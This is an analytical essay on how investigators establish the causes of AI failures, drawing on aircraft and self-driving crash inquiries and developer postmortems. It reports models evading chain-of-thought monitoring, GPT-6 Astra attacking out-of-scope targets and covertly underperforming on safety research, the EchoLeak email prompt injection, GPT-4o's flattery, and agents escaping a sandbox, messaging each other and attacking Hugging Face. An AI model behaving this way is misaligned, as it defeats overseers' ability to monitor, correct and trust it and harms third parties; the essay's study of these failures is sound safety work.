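Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation. If a task needs 300 steps in sequence, the model must write down intermediate results at least twice. Since models learn from human language, people can usually read what they write. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites experiments supporting the claim that hard enough tasks force models to reveal their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that their models depended more on their written reasoning for harder sums, which is consistent with this claim.

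On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and later training could remove that tendency. Even on hard tasks, some of the reasoning may stay in the activations. Korbak and colleagues therefore caution that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety. They also warn that developers could make reasoning text less informative by rewarding models for reasoning that looks good, or by adopting designs that reason without words. They ask developers to measure how well the text reveals misbehaviour, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

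OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported on 3 September 2026 that this property, which researchers call monitorability, had weakened in GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives figures from Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. On reasoning texts of a set length, Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

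OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra usually hides its reasoning. OpenAI also found no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text. It thought the risk of evasion might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the argument from necessity. But for a capable model, many tasks may need little reasoning. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning text. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to its system card.

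Model design may also be changing. Astra uses a looped transformer, which can send information through the same layers several times before writing the next word. If the 100-layer model looped three times, it could do all 300 steps without writing anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

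### What a transcript can support

A complete transcript shows what a model wrote and when. If the model wrote down a password at step 12 and used it at step 15, it had the password by step 12. A written plan followed by the matching action is a good reason to investigate the plan first. But the transcript alone can't show that a stated reason affected the model's actions, or rule out that an unstated one did.

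A model's mention of a factor is usually stronger evidence that the factor affected its answer than silence is evidence that it didn't. Suppose an investigator thinks it 50% likely that a hint changed an answer, and the model mentions 25% of the hints that change its answers and 5% of those that don't. If the model mentions the hint, the probability rises to 83%, but if it doesn't, the probability falls only to 44%. If the model instead mentioned 89.9% of the hints that change its answers, silence would lower the probability to about 10%. The investigator rarely knows these rates, since the published ones come from planted hints in multiple-choice questions. A mention is also weaker evidence when it describes a standard procedure, such as carrying the 1, because the model could have learned the description from its training text.

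To test a stated reason, the investigator can rerun the model from the same point, several times with the factor in the input and several times without it. Editing the relevant sentence in the reasoning and letting the model continue tests whether that sentence mattered. If the suspected reason appears in neither the input nor the reasoning, the investigator has to intervene on the activations.

A claim about motive, such as "It wanted to attack other systems", is also a hypothesis about what a model would do in other circumstances, even if the model wrote "I want to" in its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks, and Financial Express reports that Astra completed an attack on targets outside the authorised scope in 29.2% of runs. If Astra wanted to attack those targets, it would be expected to do so however clearly the instructions ruled them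 out. When the researchers told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope, the behaviour fell substantially, so the looser wording was part of the cause. The wording probably wasn't the whole cause, because Astra's reasoning had often shown that it recognised the limits it went on to exceed.

OpenAI also found that Astra worked less effectively on safety research, as thezvi describes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed this, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. It met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. This comparison shows, without relying on the model's own account, that the framing affected its performance.

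The results don't show that Astra wanted to sabotage safety research. Marcus Williams said there was no evidence of a strategy, and that the model might simply treat such tasks as suspicious without openly refusing them. One way to test his explanation is to tell the model that the work is legitimate and authorised. If he is right, the gap should shrink.

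## How do accident investigators establish causes, and what changes with a neural network?

Investigators of aircraft and road accidents also have to test explanations against evidence, and have done so for much longer. They usually start with a damaged machine, some records and several plausible explanations. The inquiry into the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service, is a good example of how they then establish a cause.

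### Two crashes and a water tank

On 10 January 1954, a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up in good weather and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped its Comet services while a committee of engineers listed possible causes, including gusts, faulty controls, a burst window panel, metal fatigue in the wing and an engine fire. They thought fire was the most likely cause but couldn't confirm it, so they called for modifications to guard against everything on the list. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April, another Comet broke up after leaving Rome and fell into the sea near Naples, killing all 21 people on board.

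*Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955), the public inquiry's report, explains why the committee hadn't suspected the main structure of the cabin. At high altitude, the air pressure inside an airliner is much higher than outside, so the skin stretches slightly on every flight. Metal that easily withstands one such load can crack after thousands of them, a process called fatigue. De Havilland had pressurised a test section of the cabin about 18,000 times before it failed, and expected each aircraft to make only about 10,000 flights.

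The second crash made fatigue in the cabin seem a more likely cause. Both aircraft had broken up near the top of their climb, and the modifications seemed to rule out many other causes. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, put a Comet that had already made 1,230 flights into a tank. Engineers filled the cabin and the tank with water, then raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate more flights. With air, a failure would have been like a 500-pound bomb going off, and would probably have destroyed the evidence of where it began. After the equivalent of another 1,830 flights, the cabin split at the corner of a window.

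The tank test showed that fatigue could burst a Comet's cabin, but not that it had done so at Elba. The aircraft in the tank had lasted 3,060 flights, real and simulated, while the Elba aircraft had made 1,290 and the Naples aircraft 900. Walter Tye, chief technical officer of the board that set airworthiness requirements, thought two cabins were unlikely to fail so early. An engineer from the research centre replied that, under high stress, one structure can survive at least nine times as many loads as another that is supposedly identical. The tank aircraft had lasted only 3.4 times as many flights as the Naples aircraft.

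The wreckage linked fatigue to the actual crash. Searchers eventually recovered about 70% of the Elba aircraft, including a piece of the cabin roof. The roof piece had signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole near the corner of a window. Marks on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had hit them while the wings were still attached, so the cabin had burst first.

The investigators also had to separate causes from effects. All four engines had similar damage where the turbines joined their shafts, which might have suggested an engine failure. The manufacturer hung a running engine from a pivot and let it swing like a pendulum. The rapid rotation produced the same damage, so the aircraft's break-up alone could have caused it.

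The inquiry concluded that fatigue had burst the cabin at Elba, but it couldn't establish whether the split began at the bolt hole or at a small manufacturing crack at the opposite corner of the window. That mattered little for the repair, because the underlying problem was high stress around all such openings. Measurements on the aircraft in the tank implied a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of a window, roughly two thirds of what the metal could bear. De Havilland's calculated figure of 28,000 was an average over two or three inches of skin, so it missed the peak.

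Another reason De Havilland's own fatigue test was misleading is that the company had earlier pressurised the same test section to twice the working pressure, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. This made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue than the metal in any Comet that carried passengers. From 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

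The government told Parliament that the first Comets would need extensive and costly modifications before airlines could use them again, as Hansard (1955) records. De Havilland gave later versions rounder windows and thicker skin, and the Comet 4 entered airline service in 1958.

### Probable causes and contributing factors

Most countries investigate aircraft accidents under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. It defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident, and a contributing factor as one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. The second definition is easier to satisfy than the but-for test. If a warning light would prevent half of all crashes of a certain kind, the lack of one can be a contributing factor in such a crash, even though nobody can say whether the light would have prevented that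 particular crash.

The US Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to determine the "probable cause" of the accidents it investigates. The board usually names a probable cause in a sentence or two, followed by any contributing factors. It does not assign blame, and the law prevents people from using its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the search for a root cause. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that investigators can always trace the chain of events further back, so where they stop is partly arbitrary. They often stop at the person closest to the accident or at a part that someone can replace. She prefers to treat safety as a problem of control, in which regulators, managers, operators and software each have to keep the process below them within safe limits. An investigator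 should then ask why each of them failed. In the Comet's case, the skin broke, but the rules for testing it had also failed as a control.

Leveson's approach also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the combination is unsafe. But it can implicate so many people and decisions that it gives little guidance on what to fix first. Naming a single probable cause gives clearer guidance but can draw attention to the wrong repair. The NTSB's best-known investigation of a self-driving car shows how much the choice between these approaches matters.

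### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat, who was there to take over if necessary, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the car's software classified Herzberg as the car approached her at about 44 mph.

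| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
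| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected the woman early enough as she walked across the road, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and treated her as a new object with no past movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. It could predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

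A correct prediction would probably have been enough to prevent the crash. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand, travelling at 44.8 mph (20 metres per second). To stop within that distance, it would have had to brake at about 20² / (2 × 74) = 2.7 m/s², and Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s².

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around Herzberg, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had designed it to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the car travelled about 19 metres and the software gave the operator no warning. By then, the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision. Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard just to reduce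 the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently before hitting her at 39 mph.

This design relied on an attentive operator who would notice a hazard without being warned. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving. Less than five months before the crash, the company reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. It could check recordings of its operators but rarely did.

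The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their growing complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

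The list of contributing factors covers much of what Leveson would ask about, but the probable cause is only the last control that failed. An attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or reduced its force, so the operator's distraction probably passes the but-for test. But replacing her would have left much of the danger in place. The NTSB called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The software's one-second delay was part of Uber's design, not a malfunction.

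### The question that stayed open

Investigators reached all of those conclusions without an account of a neural network's internals. They found the lost movement history and the delayed braking by examining the system's design and recorded data, and they learned what the operator was doing from video and phone records. Uber could also make several repairs without such an account. It changed the software to keep an object's movement history after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. It also made the Volvo's safety systems available during tests, brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

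None of the NTSB's findings explains why the software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. The training data might have contained too few people pushing bicycles, or the darkness might have contributed. The rules for combining the cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) might have favoured a misleading reading. Each explanation implies a different repair and a different set of people the software might fail to recognise.

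Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If Uber was right, the new software would have prevented this crash, but that is weaker evidence that it would avoid hitting a wheelchair user or someone carrying a large box. Keeping the movement history is a more general safeguard, because it can help the car avoid a moving object even after the software reclassifies it.

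### When the failed part is learned

The Comet's investigators could compare the stress at a window with de Havilland's calculations and the known strength of the metal. If a trained network produced the changing classifications, investigators would have no equivalent specification for its internal values. Its developer can require it to recognise pedestrians, but nobody has written down which combination of activations should represent a woman pushing a bicycle. An investigator can therefore establish that the output was wrong but still be unable to say which part of the computation departed from its design.

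A network may also have no local defect comparable to the crack beside the bolt hole. Its behaviour may depend on many weights, and if someone removes one component, others may take over. This makes it harder to reason by elimination, which was important in the Comet inquiry. Tye eventually agreed that if investigators had confidently excluded every other possible cause, fatigue would be the most probable one. The Comet investigators had a manageable list of possible causes and could test most of them, but a network has too many combinations of weights and training examples for anyone to exclude them one at a time.

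Repairing a network can also change behaviour that had nothing to do with the failure. Retraining a network to recognise people with bicycles adjusts weights that it also uses for other objects, whereas giving an aircraft rounder windows doesn't make its radio less reliable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites research in which edits to language models lowered their scores on several benchmarks. It also describes an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about reward hacking could lead it to hide the behaviour. Engineers therefore need to repeat tests that the network passed before the repair.

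Finally, the outcome may vary between runs. The Comets varied too, but engineers had long experience of how widely metal structures differ under repeated loads. There is much less experience of how often a language model that samples its words partly at random will repeat a failure. If an agent takes a harmful action in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 50 reruns will never show it. An investigator would need about 150 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Retraining adds further variation because of underspecification.

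Networks have one advantage over aircraft, which is that a developer can copy the failed network exactly and rerun it thousands of times without damaging it. The Comet investigators had to test a different aircraft from the one that crashed, and they destroyed part of it in the process. But copying the network helps only if someone has kept the right version, the inputs and a record of the environment in which it failed.

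### What to keep after an AI agent fails

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for investigating incidents with AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as sending emails or running code. It divides possible causes into three categories:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, training methods, standing instructions and scaffolding (the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools).
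- **Contextual factors** come from the task and its surroundings, such as an ambiguous request, a faulty tool or a malicious web page.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in noticing information, understanding it, choosing what to do or carrying out the choice. The term does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot and that Microsoft has since fixed. An attacker could email hidden instructions that led Copilot to disclose private information, without the user doing anything. A system factor was that the scaffolding did not block the instructions or the disclosure. A contextual factor was that the email was in an inbox Copilot could read.

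The cognitive error is less certain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have distinguished them and obeyed the attacker anyway. In the first case, clearly marking where each piece of text came from might help. In the second, the model may need further training to ignore commands from outsiders. An investigator could rerun the attack many times with and without such marking. If the marking made little difference, the first explanation would become less likely.

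That experiment requires information that public reports of the vulnerability leave out. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep three kinds of record and share them with investigators on request:

- **Activity logs** should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning, with the time of each step. For EchoLeak, they would include the email and everything Copilot did after reading it.
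- **System documentation** should include the exact version, a history of changes, and settings such as the random seed. Investigators of a serious incident may also need access to the model and its scaffolding.
- **Tool information** should cover what each tool allowed the agent to do, what the agent did with it, and the tool's state before, during and after the incident.

AI developers may delete the logs before anyone knows they matter. Searchers were still recovering pieces of the Elba aircraft seven months after it crashed. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they kept none. Ezell and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to limit storage, since logs can contain private information, but suggest keeping full logs for an initial period, and for longer if an incident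 needs investigation or an agent does riskier work, such as handling money.

These records would help investigators test explanations, but even a complete log can't show what in the training made Copilot obey the email. Ezell and colleagues also warn that the science of how agents fail is at an early stage.

The framework also covers management in less depth than the Tempe investigation did. Ezell and colleagues draw on methods that trace accidents to organisational practices, including an aviation scheme with separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision, but their three categories have no such level. At Tempe, the lost movement history would count as a system factor, but Uber's decision to remove the second operator does not clearly fit any category. Someone using the framework to investigate a company's agent would also need to ask who approved its release, who was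 supposed to monitor it, and whether they had the time and authority to stop it.

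## What have developers found when they investigated their own faulty models?

When a chatbot misbehaves, the company that runs it usually holds the only complete records, so it decides what to investigate and how much to publish. Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have each described an investigation of their own models in enough detail to compare their methods. The causes they report range from ordinary software faults to a training reward with unexpected effects.

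A company's first response is often a rollback, returning the system to an earlier version. This is a but-for test of the whole update. If the fault disappears and nothing else has changed, something in the update caused it, and investigators can conclude this without understanding the network. But a rollback doesn't show which part of the update mattered. It can also mislead if something else changes at the same time, so a stronger test is to run both versions on the same inputs, several times each.

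### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about poor answers. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

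- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first, but a routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour.
- On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips occasionally made very unlikely words or characters probable.
- At about the same time, new code for choosing the next word triggered a hidden fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for those chips.

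Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. The early complaints looked like normal variation, and the company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults had different symptoms and affected different users, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause.

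Engineers corrected the routing and rolled back the other two changes. The compiler fault was the hardest to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually reproduced it with a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors, so the fault lay in how the code ran on the TPUs.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and added a workaround. The following August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler fault that could drop the same word. The August errors therefore had at least two but-for causes, the compiler fault and the removal of the workaround.

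Anthropic suspected that the compiler fault had also affected Sonnet 4 but couldn't reproduce it there, and rolled back the change anyway. A drop in complaints afterwards would not have shown that the compiler fault was responsible, because the other two faults had affected Sonnet 4 in the same weeks. On 9 September, the programmer Simon Willison quoted an interim notice that listed Sonnet 4 as affected by what appears to be this fault (Willison, 2025). Anthropic was more cautious in its full report eight days later.

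Anthropic also denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check that from the published account, though the detail about the faults makes it more credible. Willison welcomed the detail but thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had suffered.

### Old instructions in Grok's prompt

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on the social network X, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI employees noticed the posts that morning and switched off Grok's replies in the afternoon, about 16 hours after the change they later blamed for the posts.

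Outsiders first suspected an instruction that xAI had added over the previous weekend to Grok's system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the instruction told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that xAI removed it that Tuesday. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, said that a change in training was more likely than a prompt to explain Grok's posts. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, thought Grok had been too eager to please users who were manipulating it.

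xAI then gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code had accidentally added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on them and identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to the copy of xAI's statement in *Groks instructies*, the company deleted the instructions and then reran the posts and threads that had set Grok off, to confirm that the problem was gone.

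This was a good way to test the prompt. The language model was the same with and without the instructions, so xAI could change one line at a time and compare the replies. But xAI didn't publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how often Grok produced such replies with or without each line.

The explanation also leaves out why those lines had such an extreme effect. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler, so what Grok had learned in training probably mattered too. Messing's and xAI's hypotheses could therefore both be partly right, with the instructions as the trigger and training as a background condition. xAI could have tested this by giving the same instructions to an earlier version of the model.

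Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*, reports that the historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified" and disputed that users had simply manipulated Grok. His objection somewhat weakens the claim that Grok copied hateful users, since some of its posts came without any such prompting. It does less to weaken the explanation based on the line about offending people. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the account a flimsy excuse and noted that the new prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims backed by evidence. If the antisemitic posts stopped with that instruction in place, the instruction alone wasn't enough to cause them.

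xAI published the new prompt and soon had to change it again. The name "MechaHitler" had reappeared when users asked Grok 4, its newest model, for its surname. According to xAI's explanation in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Grok had no surname, so it searched the web and found a meme about the earlier posts. Anyone who had counted uses of the name to check the first repair would have thought it had failed, when the cause was now a web search.

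Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) gives a number for a similar prompt experiment on its programming tool. It attributes several weeks of complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a prompt instruction to keep replies short. Weeks of tests before release had found no harm from the instruction. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance from the instruction, and they removed it immediately.

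InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes independent support for this account. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, which fits the reported causes. Another user claimed that the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. If so, their removal can't explain a later improvement. Some users also suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save money rather than to speed up replies. Reversing a change can show its effect, but not why the company made it. Anthropic told Fortune that computing power was scarce across the industry and that it was adding more.

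### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day.

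OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term user feedback. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but praised the longer one that followed on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), and compared it to a good report on a service outage. The longer post describes an update that combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

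In its "early assessment", OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have weakened the main reward, which had been restraining the flattery. It thought the new feedback reward had probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory increase flattery in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The rollback is strong evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but not that OpenAI's explanation is right. Suppose the main reward leaves a margin of 5 points before the model starts flattering users, and each of three changes uses up 2. Together they use 6, so removing any one would have prevented the problem. If the margin were only 3, any two changes would be enough to cause the problem, so removing one wouldn't prevent it. In both cases, each change would look safe by itself,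 and rolling back all three would fix the fault. To distinguish the cases, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with different combinations of changes. Three changes have eight possible combinations, and OpenAI listed more than three changes.

OpenAI could have found the flattery before launch, because it had already given the new version to a small group of users and compared the results with the old version. But it measured whether people liked the answers, which they did, and none of its tests before release measured flattery specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems of this kind block a launch.

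### The goblins

The investigation that examined training most closely concerned the least harmful fault, the overuse of certain words. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its staff checked the model for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company wasn't especially worried, but it looked for a cause when mentions rose much further with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

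OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion would have spread the mentions more evenly. That is sensible, but the prompt alone might have produced the same concentration.

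OpenAI then examined reinforcement learning. It compared how each reward had scored the model's attempts at the same task with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the data sets, it tended to give higher scores to attempts that mentioned a goblin or gremlin.

This is strong reason to suspect the reward, but the comparison only shows a correlation. Answers that mention goblins may also be funnier or more informal, and may have scored higher for that reason. OpenAI could test this by removing the goblin from an answer, leaving the rest unchanged, and scoring it again. The post doesn't report such a test or explain why the reward would be higher for answers that mention creatures.

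The goblins that appeared without the Nerdy prompt are harder to explain. OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt during training, and concluded that the habit had probably spread from one setting to the other, but another part of the training could have raised both. OpenAI also suggested a feedback loop, in which the model's answers mentioning goblins became training examples for later models. It found many such examples in GPT-5.5's training data, which shows that the loop was possible but not how much it contributed.

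OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 fell. This tested the effect of offering the personality to users but not the effect of the reward, because GPT-5.4 had already been trained with the reward. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. That fits OpenAI's explanation, since GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, but it also fits other causes in the training data. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If later models stop mentioning goblins, it won't be clear which change was responsible.

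Controlled retraining, with and without the reward, would be a better test. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related experiment on whether a model trained on a judge model's scores picks up the judge's preferences. The researchers scored each answer with two judges that had different preferences. If the judges gave 8 and 6, the shared part of the score was 7 and the first judge's preference added 1. In both settings where they tried this, training on the first judge's full score passed on the preference, but training on the shared part alone did not. The part they removed was only a few per cent of the variation in the scores. A small bias in a reward can therefore teach a habit, although this doesn't establish that it did so at OpenAI.

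OpenAI published its explanation the day after Wired reported that the company had instructed GPT-5.5 not to talk about goblins. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had responded to the report by joking that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) objected that OpenAI was pushing for less regulation while admitting that it was still learning how its models work. OpenAI's post had presented the investigation as progress because it produced new tools for auditing model behaviour.

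### What each company could reverse

| Fault | Time before the company noticed | What had changed | Main test | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's poor answers | About three weeks | Routing, a server setting and code for choosing words | Correcting or rolling back each change; reproducing the compiler fault | Whether the compiler fault affected Sonnet 4 |
| Grok's offensive posts | Less than a day | Outdated instructions added to the prompt | Removing lines, then rerunning the original posts | Why the lines had such an extreme effect |
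| GPT-4o's flattery | Two to three days | Several training changes at once | Rolling back the whole update | Which changes mattered, and in what combination |
| Goblins | Unclear; first measured in November 2025, with the cause found months later | A reward for the Nerdy personality, among much other training | Comparing reward scores and tracking mentions during training | Whether the reward caused the habit, and how it spread |

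Anthropic and xAI could identify causes without understanding their networks, because the faults lay outside the weights. They could reverse a server setting or delete a line of the prompt, then rerun the unchanged model. Engineers test ordinary software in the same way. Testing was still slow at Anthropic, where several faults overlapped and the evaluations didn't detect them.

The two OpenAI faults came from training, so engineers could not remove the effect of one reward from the finished model the way xAI deleted a line of text. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because the update was only days old, although this also removed any improvements in the update. The goblin habit had built up over several models, so going back to a version that predated it would have undone months of other progress. OpenAI had to rely on correlations, which were good enough to choose a repair for a harmless habit.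 A dangerous habit would give the company a much stronger reason to pay for retraining, or to estimate the effects of particular examples with influence functions.

Companies also have to decide whether to explain a fault before disclosing it. In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaviour whether or not it had "fully explained or mitigated" the problem, according to Pearl's *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (2026). Outsiders can then look for the same behaviour in other models while the cause is still unknown.

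## What did the investigations of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion explain?

A few weeks before it adopted that policy, OpenAI published a report on a much more serious failure. In July 2026, the company was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent was meant to work alone, without access to the internet. Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service, and then a way onto the internet. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into parts of its production systems and copied private data and code. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents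 on 20 July.

Two reports followed in August. OpenAI blamed the intrusion on a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the other report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They relied on the agents' own records, and had not seen OpenAI's report or checked its claims.

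### Tasks that no model had solved

In an ExploitGym task, an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness provides no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

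This is an association, though a fairly strong one. The agents didn't choose their tasks, so an inclination to cheat can't explain which agents got the unsolved ones. But agents stop once they solve their task, so those that can't solve theirs work longer and have more time to come across the board. Agents with the same task also formed teams, which may have kept some tasks under discussion.

Having an unsolved task wasn't enough by itself to make an agent use the board. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents used the board.

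The agents' written reasoning supports OpenAI's explanation, though it is a good lead rather than proof. The agent that started the main board concluded that its task was impossible before it posted its first request for help. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

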